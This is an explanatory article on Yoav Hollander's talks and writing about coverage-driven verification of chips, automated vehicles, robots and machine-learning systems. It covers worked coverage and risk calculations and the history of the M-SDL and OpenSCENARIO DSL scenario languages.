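# Yoav Hollander's talks and interviews on verifying automated vehicles and AI

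## Who is Yoav Hollander, and what method does he argue for?

Yoav Hollander is an Israeli engineer and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career on verification, by which he means finding bugs in an engineered system before they annoy a customer, destroy a project or kill somebody. He created "e", a language for describing tests for computer chips, and co-founded Foretellix, which sells tools for testing automated vehicles (AVs), whose software does the driving in some or all conditions. Since 2015 he has argued in talks and on his blog that engineers can test robots, AVs and AI systems the way they test chips.

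Hollander founded Verisity, a supplier of verification software to chip makers, in 1995 and stayed until Cadence Design Systems bought it ten years later (Sinai, 2020, *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix*). He then became chief technology officer of Cadence's verification division. The "e" language is now IEEE standard 1647. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as author or co-author of that standard and of Portable Stimulus, a standard from the industry body Accellera. His biography on the Foretellix website credits him with inventing both "e" and its testing methodology, but in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (July 2026), he wrote that he "co-originated" the method.

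Sources disagree about when Foretellix began. In *Some good comments I got lately about requirements*, Hollander (2015) was already describing his research as work "in Foretellix", and he spoke under that name in Haifa the same year. Press accounts give 2017 or 2018; Sinai says he founded it in early 2018 with Ziv Binyamini, a former Verisity colleague, and Gil Amid, a former Intel vice president. Foretellix was probably a research project that became a company once it had partners and investors. The company's language for describing traffic situations, M-SDL, became the main concept behind the industry standard now named ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL.

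### How coverage-driven verification works

The method exists because nobody can test everything. In *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016), a long post on Foretellix's blog, Hollander gives the example of an arithmetic unit on a chip that receives two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for add, subtract, multiply or divide. Those 66 bits of input allow about 74 billion billion possible operations, and he supposes a limit of one million test runs. Choosing inputs uniformly at random would waste most of those runs. For example, errors at zero are an obvious risk in arithmetic, but a random 32-bit number is zero only about once in four billion draws.

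So the engineer sorts the inputs into kinds that might behave differently (zero, the largest and smallest values, small negatives, big positives) and gives each kind a share of the runs. Knowledge of the design adds more kinds. If the unit multiplies by table lookup when both numbers are below 64, and by a slower procedure otherwise, then 63, 64 and 65 should get their own runs, because a programmer who wrote "less than or equal" instead of "less than" will have left a bug at that boundary. Hollander compares the design to a box of sand with stones hidden in it, and each test to an arrow shot through the box. If two corners look suspicious, the tester might aim 30% of the arrows at each and the remaining 40% at everything else, since the suspicion may be wrong.

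Coverage-driven verification (CDV) makes a repeating procedure of this:

1. Engineers choose the dimensions that matter, such as weather, speed or road type, and the values to distinguish within each. This list is the coverage map. One cell of it, say "rain and short gap", is a bucket.
2. A generator produces tests at random, within constraints that rule out impossible situations. Every test gets fresh values, including for details that nobody is counting.
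3. The tests run, usually in simulation, while a monitor compares what the system does with checks that the engineers have written.
4. The monitor also records which buckets each run reached. Asking for a situation does not guarantee it: a test may call for a full memory buffer inside a chip and never manage to fill it.
5. A management tool merges the results of many runs, so that engineers can see empty buckets and group similar failures together.
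6. The engineers write new scenarios aimed at the gaps, fix what they found, and go round again.

Step 6 is the expensive one because somebody has to work out why a bucket stays empty and what would fill it, whereas software can generate a million tests overnight. In Foretellix's *Dynamic verification in one picture* (2017), Hollander called this slow work for "very experienced and expensive people" and said that attempts to automate it had not yet been very successful.

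The loop's percentage also needs careful interpretation. One visit to a bucket seldom exposes every bug there, so engineers set a required number of visits, each with different random details. The percentage can fall as testing improves, because when engineers find a bug in an area they had ignored, they add buckets for that whole area, and these start out empty.

### A cut-in, worked through

In this vocabulary, a scenario is a described situation with parameters that a tester can vary. One example is a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated vehicle. In an invented project, engineers might distinguish 5 speeds, 4 gap sizes, 3 kinds of weather and 4 types of road.

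The four dimensions have 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. That is manageable, but each added dimension multiplies the number, and ten dimensions of four values each give more than a million. Testers usually cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Speed and gap make 20 pairs, speed and weather 15, speed and road 20, gap and weather 12, gap and road 16, and weather and road 12, for a total of 95. Each test has one value in every dimension, so it covers 6 pairs. Twenty well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 95, and fewer are not, because speed and gap alone make 20 pairs and each test covers only one of those.

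Hollander recommends much the same way of starting in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, signed Yoav, in *Coverage driven alignment*: cross two dimensions, or even take them singly, and randomise all the others. Random tests fill the map quickly at the beginning and slowly at the end. With every value equally likely, 50 random cut-ins leave four or five of the 95 pairs untouched on average. Part of the coverage report at that point might look like this:

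| Bucket | Tests | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, shortest gap | 5 | 3 |
| Dry, shortest gap | 4 | 0 |
| Snow, motorway | 4 | 0 |
| Highest speed, shortest gap | 0 | – |

The last row is the most useful because it shows that the pair that looks most dangerous has not been tested, which a total of "50 tests, 3 failures" would have hidden. In the rain row, three of five runs failed, compared with none of four at the same gap in the dry. That difference could be chance, so an engineer would run a few hundred more tests, keeping rain and the shortest gap fixed and varying everything else.

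A set of 20 tests that covers all 95 pairs still reaches only 20 of the 240 full combinations, so it can miss a fault that appears only when snow, high speed and a particular type of road occur together. Engineers who suspect such a fault can count triples, but this requires more tests.

They have no such remedy for a dimension that nobody listed. Suppose the problem arises when the car cutting in is towing a trailer. The map has no trailer bucket, so the report shows no zero to alert the testers and can reach 100% without a trailer in any test. Random generation helps a little if the simulator happens to vary what cars tow, because some tests will then include trailers, though uncounted, and the ordinary collision check will catch a crash with one. More runs won't help if the simulator contains no trailers. In the 2016 Foretellix post, Hollander concedes that the testers "may have forgotten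 to specify some coverage" and that running tests brings no absolute guarantees in any case.

### Hand-written tests and proofs

The older alternative is the hand-written test, which chip engineers call a directed test. For example, an engineer might specify one cut-in, at one speed and one gap, on a dry motorway, and write down the expected result. Such tests are easy to understand and repeat, and Hollander accepts that a handful are enough where the need for verification is low. An engineer could even hand-write the 20 tests that cover all the pairs. But those tests would use the same values every night, while a generator draws a new speed within the range each time. Hand-written tests also seldom produce situations that their authors didn't imagine.

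Formal verification replaces tests with proof. For a block of a chip, an engineer specifies which inputs to assume and what must always hold, and a solver called a model checker searches the possible behaviours mathematically. It either finds the exact sequence of inputs that breaks the rule or proves that no such sequence exists, sometimes only up to a set number of steps. Passing tests cannot prove this, however many there are. But the block must be small enough for the solver to handle, and the model must include everything relevant, which rules out a whole car with its sensors, learned components, tyres and other road users.

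Hollander counts formal verification as one kind of verification, though he notes that many of its practitioners use the word only for their own work. He thinks formal verification applies more narrowly than people assume, but he calls formal techniques for steering tests towards hard-to-reach buckets an under-appreciated field. He built two companies on the testing side, which may bias his judgement, but his objection about size does not depend on who makes it. He also claims no proof for his own method.

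### Spec bugs

Proof and testing both check a system against written requirements, so both can miss errors in the requirements themselves. In the slide deck *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". His standard example is a real incident in which a delivery robot stood still where a crossing met the pavement, blocking a woman in a wheelchair from getting off the crossing. The robot had not hit anyone or broken a rule that its designers had set. He suggests that probably none of them had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

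Hollander had been using a grimmer example since Foretellix's *It's the spec bugs that kill you* (2015), which took it from the software engineer Michael Jackson. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS device, saw the low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset the coordinates to its own location after a battery change, so the strike killed the soldier and three others. Whoever programmed the restart had probably followed the specification and tested against it, but Hollander argues that somebody higher up should have seen what "do not harm the operator" implied for a battery change.

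He holds that most of the bugs that kill people and projects are of this kind. He bases this on his experience as an engineer and on some striking cases. He gives no count, and one would be hard to make because almost any failure can be described as a missing requirement after an accident.

CDV might have found the delivery robot bug even though nobody had thought of it, but two things would have had to go right. First, the generator would have had to bring together a stationary robot, a kerb ramp and a wheelchair user, which could happen by chance if the simulator varied all three. Second, a check would have had to register the result as a failure. A collision check would not have done so, but a broader one, such as "no pedestrian is stuck in the road", might have. Hollander's suggestions address both requirements. He recommends mixing many dimensions lightly, looking for early signs of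 trouble as well as crashes, and generalising from each spec bug to related bugs. He also borrows from Jackson the idea of a catalogue of hazards that recur across very different systems, including initialisation, mode changes and mistaken identity. A tester with "initialisation" on the list might well have asked what the GPS device does after a battery change, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

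### Talks and what survives of them

Hollander's public talks are unevenly documented. He wrote about his visits to the Haifa Verification Conference, an annual meeting with many chip engineers in the audience, in Foretellix's *HVC’2015 trip report* (2015) and *HVC’2016 trip report* (2016). Foretellix's *Misc. stuff* (2015) gives the date of the earlier talk. The organiser's announcement, Vadim's *Tel Aviv* (2015), is the source for a meetup of LessWrong readers in Tel Aviv, and an abstract, Hollander's *Autonomous Vehicles Verification* (2019), is the source for a chip-verification conference. The 2025 slide deck links to a recording of a longer session for people connected with Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA.

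The evidence for two further events shows only that Hollander was due to speak. He announced one, a symposium, on the Foretellix blog. The other was a conference whose programme was published by FISITA (2026), the international federation of automotive engineers. The conference session was about SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The table excludes interviews with his colleagues, such as Sinai's article, which quotes Binyamini throughout and never Hollander.

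| Date | Event | Form | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 October 2015 | LessWrong meetup, Tel Aviv | Talk and discussion | Vadim's announcement, with abstract |
| 17 November 2015 | Haifa Verification Conference | Invited talk | Slides; own report on the Foretellix blog |
| November 2016 | Haifa Verification Conference | Talk in a special session | 55-minute video with questions; slides; own report on the Foretellix blog |
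| 2018 | Autonomous Vehicles Test and Development Symposium, Novi, Michigan | Conference talk | Advance notice on the Foretellix blog |
| 2019 | Verification Futures | Conference talk | Abstract; slides |
| 2025, by 2 October | Session for ARIA / Safeguarded AI | Talk | 90-minute recording; slides |
| 2 October 2025 | Presentation on spec bugs, event not named | Talk | Slides by Hollander |
| 11 July 2026 | FISITA Intelligent Safety Conference, Changchun | Talk in the SOTIF session | FISITA programme entry |

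## Can one testing method serve chips, robots and machine learning?

Hollander spoke on this question at the Haifa Verification Conference in November 2015, as one of five invited speakers. The conference proceedings, *Hardware and Software* (Piterman, 2015), include abstracts for the other four but not for him, so the main record of his talk is his own report on the Foretellix blog. Six days before the talk, he had made the argument at greater length in Foretellix's *Is a Universal Verification Framework possible?* (2015).

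On stage, Hollander described "verification tribes", groups of engineers who all test complicated products but don't talk to each other enough. He asked whether anyone knew what "HIL" meant, and three people raised their hands in a big room of what he considered fairly savvy verification people. HIL stands for hardware-in-the-loop, where testers connect real equipment, such as a brake controller, to a simulator that feeds it signals as if the car were moving. He wrote afterwards that a car engineer would assume anyone who didn't know the term was very new to verification or "just plain dumb".

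The show of hands is decent evidence that many people in that room did not know the car industry's vocabulary. It is harder to tell whether the tribes could share tools, as Hollander proposed. He suggested a unified verification framework, meaning one suite of tools with plug-ins for each industry, and a generic verification language to go with it, like the hardware verification languages that include his own "e".

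### How different the fields are

Hollander did not think the tribes' habits were mere custom. In the post he went through about ten fields and noted what makes each one awkward for a common tool. Some of them:

| Field | What sets its testing apart |
| --- | --- |
| Chip modules | Failure is expensive, so verification takes half the engineering effort; CDV is the common method |
| Machine learning | Testers cannot see how the system arrives at its outputs, and it may change while in use |
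| Robots, drones and AVs | The surroundings are open-ended and the requirements hard to write |
| Security | Testers mostly feed in bad input and watch for crashes and memory leaks |
| Power plants, airports, hospitals | Staff and their procedures are part of the system under test |
| City transport | Testers look almost entirely for poor performance |

He argued that many of these differences are matters of degree. Security testers concentrate on erroneous input, for example, but nearly every field needs to test some of it, because many safety bugs start when error handling goes wrong. All the fields also face some form of trade-off between writing a narrow scenario and checking the outcome in detail, and allowing almost any behaviour but checking only for a crude failure such as a crash. Security is at one end of that range, and a common tool could support all of it.

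His main precedent was the chip industry. Engineers who tested Ethernet controllers, arithmetic units and memory caches once seemed to live in "different kingdoms", he wrote, but over about 20 years they converged on CDV. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because those modules were all hardware with fairly complete specifications and repeatable simulations, and robots usually have neither.

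His better argument was that an automated vehicle contains chips, learned components, security risks and traffic problems, and if each has its own incompatible tools, nobody can easily combine the results. He also expected legal pressure for a common method. If AVs cut fatal accidents in the United States from about 100 a day to 20, that would be a very good result, but lawyers could still blame insufficient testing for a few of the remaining accidents each day. Regulators would eventually write strict requirements, perhaps similar ones for cars, drones and domestic robots.

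Even so, the post called the full framework "probably impossible (for now)" and suggested smaller steps, including a shared theory and shared modules. IBM's research lab in Haifa had already done something like sharing modules, reusing its engines for constraints, coverage and analysis in separate tools for hardware, software and security.

### The objections in Haifa

One audience member said the framework would never work because security keeps producing needs that other fields don't share. Their examples were self-modifying code, which model checkers cannot handle, and return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of code already in the program. Hollander called his answer "not so confident". He said security will always need some things of its own, but much can still be shared.

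That reply is fairly convincing, partly because of other talks at the same conference. Several were about fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs to find security holes. AFL, a fuzzer Hollander discussed in his report, counts which blocks of code run directly after which others, and favours alterations that raise those counts. This is close to the CDV loop with a different coverage map. Hollander asked two presenters whether their techniques could work outside security, and both suspected they could. But failures are easy to identify in fuzzing, and Hollander acknowledged that a tool for ordinary verification would need some knowledge of what the product is supposed to do.

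The computer scientist Moshe Vardi objected that the world cannot agree even on one programming language, so a generic verification language (GVL) had little chance. Hollander replied that programmers can at least choose among several good general languages, whereas "we currently have exactly zero GVLs to choose from". That is a good reason to build one, but Vardi doubted that the tribes would adopt it, and three or four competing GVLs would leave them about as divided as before. Hollander's own post contains evidence for Vardi's view. In it, he lists UML, SystemC, Modelica and other modelling languages that were meant to be universal, and says that none became so despite a lot of effort. Foretellix's later scenario language was narrower, covering only vehicles.

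Several people asked which notation the framework should use for the product, its surroundings and the scenarios. Hollander said he was not sure, but that there should be several, and certainly not just the diagram languages UML and SysML. This narrows the proposal, because if each field keeps its own notation, the fields share only the underlying machinery, which is roughly what IBM had built.

The last group of comments was closer to a design requirement, and he recorded no rebuttal. Several people wanted all scenarios to be "soft", so that something outside a scenario could influence or partly override it. For example, a cut-in scenario might fix the other car's speed and the weather. Someone who wanted the same cut-in in fog, with the other driver braking halfway through, would have to copy and edit the scenario. With a soft scenario, they could instead impose the fog and the braking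 from outside and leave the rest to chance.

### Robots and learned components

Softness matters most when engineers need a second tool to steer the tests. At the same conference, Kerstin Eder and colleagues from Bristol presented their use of CDV to test code for robots that interact directly with people. They followed a pattern Hollander called CDV plus model-based testing. When random tests leave a coverage bucket empty, the engineers build a simplified model of the situation and use it to find a sequence of events that would fill the bucket. Ideally, they then run that sequence many times with everything else randomised. Matan Vax of Cadence told Hollander that the work showed, again, why CDV alone is not enough.

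The Bristol work is the most direct evidence from the conference that the chip method can be applied to robots, though it also needed this addition. According to later posts on Foretellix's blog, Hollander was creating a minimal CDV framework for autonomous robots himself and exploring a collaboration with the Bristol group.

Machine learning was harder. A month before the 2015 talk, in Foretellix's *Verification challenges of autonomous systems* (2015), he explained that a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and that an engineer can learn little from reading them. Testers therefore cannot check the network module by module. They also cannot be sure what it will do in a situation that was not in its training examples, such as encountering a bus with a person painted on its side. If they fix a failure by adding that case to the training examples, they need a lot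 more testing to find out whether they removed the whole fault or just some instances of it.

He thought none of the existing remedies was really good. Developers routinely hold back part of their data and test on it, but this shows only that the network has done more than memorize its training examples. Some add a hand-written safety monitor that can overrule the network. Others had tried formal methods, without much success in his view, though he admitted he was biased.

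His alternative was to keep the network opaque and make the test environment modular, with one part that identifies risks and another that judges how well the car avoided them. Designers could also train the network to output what it has just observed and what it will do next, so testers can tell a failure to see a pedestrian from a failure to brake. He added that the same environment could produce rare, dangerous examples for training. He presented this approach as a strong contender with its own problems, especially the difficulty of generating realistic camera and radar streams that are consistent with each other.

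### Probabilistic model checking

Hollander returned to Haifa for the 2016 conference, held on 14–17 November according to IBM Research's *HVC 2016*, and gave a talk called "Verifying Intelligent Autonomous Systems". In his report on the Foretellix blog, he warned regular readers they would probably find little new in the talk except probabilistic model checking, which was also the subject of the next talk, by Shashank Pathak.

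Ordinary model checking can show whether a system could ever reach a bad state. For a car in traffic the answer is nearly always yes, so the result is of little use. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely the bad state is. It works when the system behaves like a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next move depends only on the current state.

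Many learned controllers fit this description, at least approximately. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in each state. Its designers usually assume that each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. Training settles which action the program will choose, leaving only the probabilities, so the controller and its modelled world together form a Markov chain.

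An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a car's perception has become unreliable, and call this state "degraded". At each time step one of three things happens:

| Next state | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Normal driving | 0.900 |
| Still degraded | 0.099 |
| Collision | 0.001 |

Let *p* be the probability that the episode ends in a collision. The collision can happen on this step, or the car can stay degraded and face the same odds again, so *p* = 0.001 + 0.099*p*. That gives *p* = 0.001 / 0.901, which is one episode in 901, or about 0.11%. An engineer estimating *p* by simulation would need about 90,000 episodes to see 100 collisions, and the estimate would still typically be off by about 10%.

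Hollander wrote that he and Pathak agreed this was not enough on its own. One reason was that the chain describes a single module, while the full system may have 100 million lines of code, some of which indirectly affect that module. If a fault elsewhere in the car sometimes delays the braking command, the true chance of collision is higher than the chain's 0.001 per step.

His other reason was that the training data may omit something rare and serious, such as black ice. In the invented example, if ice lowered the chance of recovery to 0.5 per step and raised the chance of collision to 0.05, about 9% of degraded episodes on ice would end in a collision. If one episode in a hundred happened on ice, the overall rate would be about 0.2%, nearly double the figure correctly calculated from a model without ice.

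Hollander concluded that engineers still need something like CDV for the full system. The single-module argument supports this well, since a full-system test runs the code that the chain leaves out. Black ice is a problem for both methods, since a simulator may omit it too.

### What testing cannot count

Testing has the opposite weakness, which he described in Foretellix's *Checking probabilistic components* (2016), a post he linked from his report on the talk. CDV deliberately makes rare situations common, so the share of failing tests is a poor measure of how often a failure would occur on the road. If the tests contain ten times the normal number of sharp turns, he considered it "hopelessly naïve" to simply divide the failures by ten, because the effects mostly don't scale in proportion.

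Some errors count as failures only when they are frequent. Hollander's example is a car that drifts out of its lane, which might be acceptable once every 100 miles. If the rate is ten times higher on hilly roads with the sun ahead, an accident in which two neighbouring cars drift towards each other becomes about 100 times as likely there. Engineers who have listed "hilly, sun ahead" as a combination of conditions can count the drifts in it. He called detecting such increases in combinations nobody listed "an open research problem".

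A reader who tested car transmissions with a similar method confirmed the difficulty in a comment on the post. The tests were full of corner cases, so the reader's team could not estimate absolute probabilities. They looked instead for sudden rises in violations from one release to the next.

Unclear pass-fail criteria are probably the biggest obstacle to using the chip method unchanged in other fields. A chip test typically has a yes-or-no check, such as whether a packet left a router with the data it arrived with, so a random test that triggers a bug once will report it. A single drift out of a lane doesn't prove that an automated vehicle (AV) has a bug. The abstract of Hollander's 2019 talk to chip engineers listed less well-defined pass-fail criteria among the things that set AVs apart.

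### Combining tests with proofs

By 2017, Hollander held that robots and vehicles should be verified mainly by testing, with formal methods in supporting roles. He developed this position mostly in writing. He did not attend the 2016 workshop on verifying autonomous systems at ICRA, a robotics conference, but he watched the four-and-a-half-hour video and responded in Foretellix's *The ICRA 2016 verification workshop* (2016).

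At the workshop, Michael Fisher of Liverpool University proposed dividing a robot's software in two. Learned components could handle low-level control, while a "rational agent" written in readable rules would make the higher-level decisions. Engineers could then try to prove that the agent always intends the right thing, such as braking for a pedestrian, even though the car may not stop in time on a wet road. Hollander thought this reasonable, but he doubted that the rules would stay simple enough for proof, and he still wanted tests of the whole machine.

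He gave a similar response to shield synthesis, which Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology presented at Haifa in 2016. Engineers write safety rules in a formal language, and a tool turns them into a software module, the shield, which replaces any unsafe output with a safe one. The shield is correct by construction with respect to its rules, but Hollander said it still needs testing, partly because the rules themselves may contain spec bugs.

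New results did change Hollander's view a little. In Foretellix's *Formal verification of really-complex systems* (2017), he discussed Reluplex, a solver that had proved properties of a small neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One of these properties was that the network always advises "everything OK" when the other aircraft is far enough away. He had assumed that even this was not yet possible, though he did not see how the technique would extend to a network that turns camera pixels into objects. He also admired APEX, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Like a model checker for a chip block, it searches exhaustively, covering the possible speeds and positions in a manoeuvre such as a lane change, within stated uncertainties.

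Any failing case such a search finds can also be used directly as a test, and Hollander expected formal techniques to play a growing part in producing interesting tests. This seems the most practical form of his combination, because a counterexample from a simplified model is useful even when a proof about that model would establish little about the real car.

A reader of the post asked whether engineers could build verified "fortresses of safety" and accept lower quality around them. Hollander didn't think this would be enough, because "one can have terrible bugs in a system built from fully-verified modules". Each module may be correct on its own, but the designers may have made different assumptions about each other's modules.

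Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia argue in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* that formal methods will play an essential role in making AVs safe. They use "formal methods" to cover modelling, synthesis and checks while the vehicle is running, as well as verification, so part of their disagreement with Hollander is about what the term means. Hollander welcomed several of those uses and mainly disputed the idea that proof would replace testing of the full system.

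Hollander also thought people would have to keep writing rules, however good machine learning became. In Foretellix's *Where Machine Learning meets rule-based verification* (2017), he imagined using a trained network as a checker to grade each drive for risk and delay. He argued that regulators would find this absurd as the only test, because they would want to see which scenarios the manufacturer ran and which checks it applied. One compromise was to start with a clear rule, such as not hitting the car being overtaken, run many random overtakes, and use machine learning to find groups of worrying cases. People could then write further rules for those groups. He wrote that how to combine rules and learned components in general was an open problem.

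The slides from Hollander's October 2025 presentation again treat scenario-based CDV as the main technique and formal methods as one of the others. They apply CDV to cars, drones, robots and a mine where a central computer controls three autonomous trucks. The scenarios and checks are specific to each kind of system, so an engineer moving from cars to mines can reuse the testing loop but has to rewrite most of the tests.

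## How did he say the safety of automated vehicles should be measured?

Hollander worked out his method, including what testers should count, most fully for cars. He set out the argument in *AVT Expo Interview* (Verpraet, 2019), published in the trade magazine *Autonomous Vehicle International*. Many companies, he said, could already get a car to sense its surroundings, plan a route and control its movements. The hard part was making it safe enough in edge cases, which are rare and awkward situations, and this had forced the industry to revise its launch forecasts. For the remaining work, manufacturers, regulators and the public all needed to measure how well a car copes with particular conditions, such as rain, a certain city, a kind of junction or the local driving style, because promises and technical specifications were not enough.

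Hollander said safety should be measured by scenario, such as a cut-in, using a tool to count how often each scenario happened, in simulation or on the road, and summarize how the car did. He said testers would try "every possible permutation" of the variables, but he can't have meant this literally, because in his written work he calls for testing chosen buckets of values instead.

The last step was a shared language. Within a manufacturer, simulation teams have to hand work over to the people who drive real cars. Regulators, insurers and local governments may want to compare several manufacturers. He argued that if all these groups define "cut-in" in the same formal way, they can compare the results of independent tests.

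Hollander was also describing his company's product. Foretellix (2019) had announced its testing tool, Foretify, two days before the interview appeared, and he told Verpraet that the first customers were starting to use it. A year later, the abstract for his co-founder's talk, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Ensuring AV and ADAS Safety* (Binyamini, 2020), opened with almost the same words as Hollander's first answer, including the "fundamentals" that "work just fine". That answer was probably the company's standard pitch, but it fits what Hollander had been writing on his blog since 2018, so there is little reason to doubt that he believed it.

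The interview advertised his talk at a symposium in Stuttgart later that month, "Using portable scenarios and coverage metrics to ensure AV safety". *Foretellix open language to address programming challenges faced by AV developers* (Symonds, 2019) announced another talk in Novi, Michigan, in October. The evidence for each talk is an advance notice that gives little beyond the title.

Hollander spoke on 13 November 2018 at a workshop run by ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, with about 130 other people attending in person or online. According to his account in Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation* (2018), he said that a scenario language should be concise, composable, measurable and portable. By portable he meant that one definition should work on any simulator or test track, under different countries' rules, and for both manufacturers and regulators. In the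 discussions that followed, people thought this highly desirable but pretty hard to achieve.

### Did it happen, and did the car do well?

Hollander thought it impractical to make thousands of runs identical across organisations, except for very simple tests. The car under test makes its own decisions, so if a tester specifies a cut-in at a gap of 10 metres, the car may slow down early and the cut-in won't happen as planned. Simulators also differ in how they move the surrounding traffic.

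He proposed using every scenario definition in two ways. A tool can use the definition of a cut-in actively, to try to bring one about, and a monitor can use it passively, to recognise when one has happened and determine its speed and gap. Only the passive use must be exactly the same everywhere, so that testers can count cut-ins the same way in simulation, on a test track and in recordings of ordinary traffic.

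This is a good answer to the counting problem, but the three cut-ins still aren't equally good evidence. Hollander explained in Foretellix's *Stuttgart impressions* (2018) that many simulations bypass the cameras and feed the planning software a list of objects. Passing such a test doesn't show that the car would have seen the other vehicle. He also reported that many simulators can't reproduce a run exactly. If a failure doesn't recur in the next run, engineers can't tell whether they have fixed it.

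Judging how well the car performed is separate from checking whether a scenario happened, and Hollander warned in Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics* (2019) that people often confuse the two. In his Verification Futures abstract that year, he listed vague pass-fail criteria alongside the mix of software, hardware, learned components and mechanics. Those vague criteria weaken the promise of the interview, because two organisations with a common language can agree on how many rainy cut-ins a car has encountered and still disagree about how many it handled well. Hollander thought the same behaviour might deserve very different grades in Boston and Bangalore.

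### The case against sampling ordinary driving

In Foretellix's *Don't stay in Monte Carlo (for AV verification)* (2019), Hollander argued that engineers should begin with Monte Carlo simulation but then move beyond it. He was responding to several people who had told him that most testing should be done this way. In these simulations, a computer picks speeds, roads, traffic and pedestrians at random, as often as they occur in real life. He wrote that this is a good way to check that a new system can turn, merge and obey traffic lights. After that, ordinary driving, an illustrative 95% of the total, becomes fairly safe, and most of the remaining bugs are in rarer situations, such as a woman walking a bicycle across a dark motorway.

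Aiming the tests reduces the distance that testers must simulate. Suppose a failure needs a combination of events that occurs once in a million kilometres of ordinary driving. Testers would have to simulate about 3 million kilometres to have a 95% chance of encountering it. If they make the combination a thousand times more common, they need to simulate only about 3,000 kilometres. They must first have some idea of what to make more common, which is why Hollander recommends starting from a library of dangerous ingredients and mixing in a few at a time.

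Defenders of Monte Carlo say that only their method, and not aimed tests, can estimate how often a failure would happen on the road. Hollander replied that Monte Carlo can't estimate this either when a system is complex and has a lot of software.

### How much risk is left

When testing stops, manufacturers still want to know how dangerous the car is. Hollander addressed this in Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV* (2021), where residual risk means, roughly, the harm a vehicle will cause after release. For comparison, he gave a figure of about 7 deaths per billion kilometres for human drivers in the United States.

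Some of the risk changes smoothly with conditions. If a car brakes late for a pedestrian, it may hit them, and if it brakes early, the car behind may hit it. When engineers know how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs, a computer can calculate this risk from simulations. The risk from software faults and spec bugs doesn't change so smoothly, and for these Hollander proposed a rougher procedure. Engineers test and fix until they are finding few new bugs, then take the bugs from the last two weeks or so. For each one, they estimate how often it would have occurred on the road and how much harm it would have done. They add these up and multiply by "some healthy factor" to allow for bugs they haven't found.

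The three bugs below are Hollander's examples of faults that could make a car brake too late for a cyclist. The numbers are invented.

| When the fault occurs | Times per billion km | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per billion km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after the driver hands over control | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| During an urgent message from another vehicle | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| On a bridge with traffic below | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |

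The total is 1.6 deaths per billion kilometres. Multiplying it by a factor of 3 gives an estimate of 4.8, which is safer than human drivers, while a factor of 5 gives 8, which is more dangerous. The engineers choose the factor, so whether the vehicle is rated safer than human drivers depends on their choice. The procedure also assumes that undiscovered bugs resemble the most recently discovered ones, and this assumption fails for anything the simulator cannot produce.

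Hollander acknowledged the need for judgement and looked for a better method. In Foretellix's *ADS residual risk* (2021), he described his correspondence with several researchers, including Marcel Böhme, who had adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. Applied to software, the method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal an error. But it gives that chance per test rather than per kilometre, and it doesn't account for how serious the error is or for engineers changing the tests every week. Hollander concluded that no good automatic method existed.

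Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testing by scenario is more efficient than counting miles, but that fundamental questions persist about when testers may stop. A coverage figure therefore shows what a manufacturer has tested much better than it shows how safe the car is.

### What regulators should see

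In the 2018 post about the ASAM workshop, Hollander compared two policies for regulators. They could require, say, 100 runs on a test track and 10,000 in simulation. Or they could require those runs and also inspect the coverage from the manufacturer's own billion or so runs, auditing the plan and picking individual runs at random. He preferred the second policy, because a small fixed set of tests misses edge cases and manufacturers may tune their cars to pass it.

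He didn't think coverage would be enough by itself. He placed it below the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. For example, a garage might remount a camera slightly crooked. Testers can check how the car drives with the camera at an angle, but the safety case should also contain the garage's contract and procedures.

According to Foretellix, United Nations rules have since moved in this direction. The company writes in its undated guide, *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, that a new regulation on automated driving, UN R185, requires manufacturers to show the coverage they achieved across simulation, track and road. It also claims to have brought the idea to the forum in early 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' directory entry, *Foretellix*, lists the company as an expert participant, which is evidence that it took part but not that it influenced the rules.

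### From M-SDL to OpenSCENARIO DSL

When Hollander spoke at an ASAM workshop in 2018, OpenSCENARIO was an XML format suited to specifying exactly who moves where and when. Engineers from Daimler and BMW said at the same workshop that they wanted a higher-level language. Foretellix was already developing one.

In the 2019 interview he said the company had decided to put its language, M-SDL, in the public domain. That September it released M-SDL under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. He wrote in Foretellix's *M-SDL, the autonomous vehicles verification language, is now open* (2019) that the hardest trade-off was making the language readable for people who don't program and powerful enough for scenarios nobody had yet imagined. Symonds lists Volvo Group, the testing firm TÜV SÜD and a Bristol University laboratory among the partners. According to SAE International,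 hundreds of engineers had downloaded the specification by March 2020. A month later Foretellix (2020) announced that ASAM's concept document for the next OpenSCENARIO used M-SDL for all its examples of a scenario language.

ASAM (2022) released OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0 in July 2022. It then split the XML format and the new language into separate standards to prevent confusion (ASAM, *Backward compatibility*), and the language became OpenSCENARIO DSL, for "domain-specific language". Version 2.2.0 followed on 19 March 2026. ASAM (2026) credits more than two dozen organisations as authors, including BMW, Bosch, Siemens and Foretellix.

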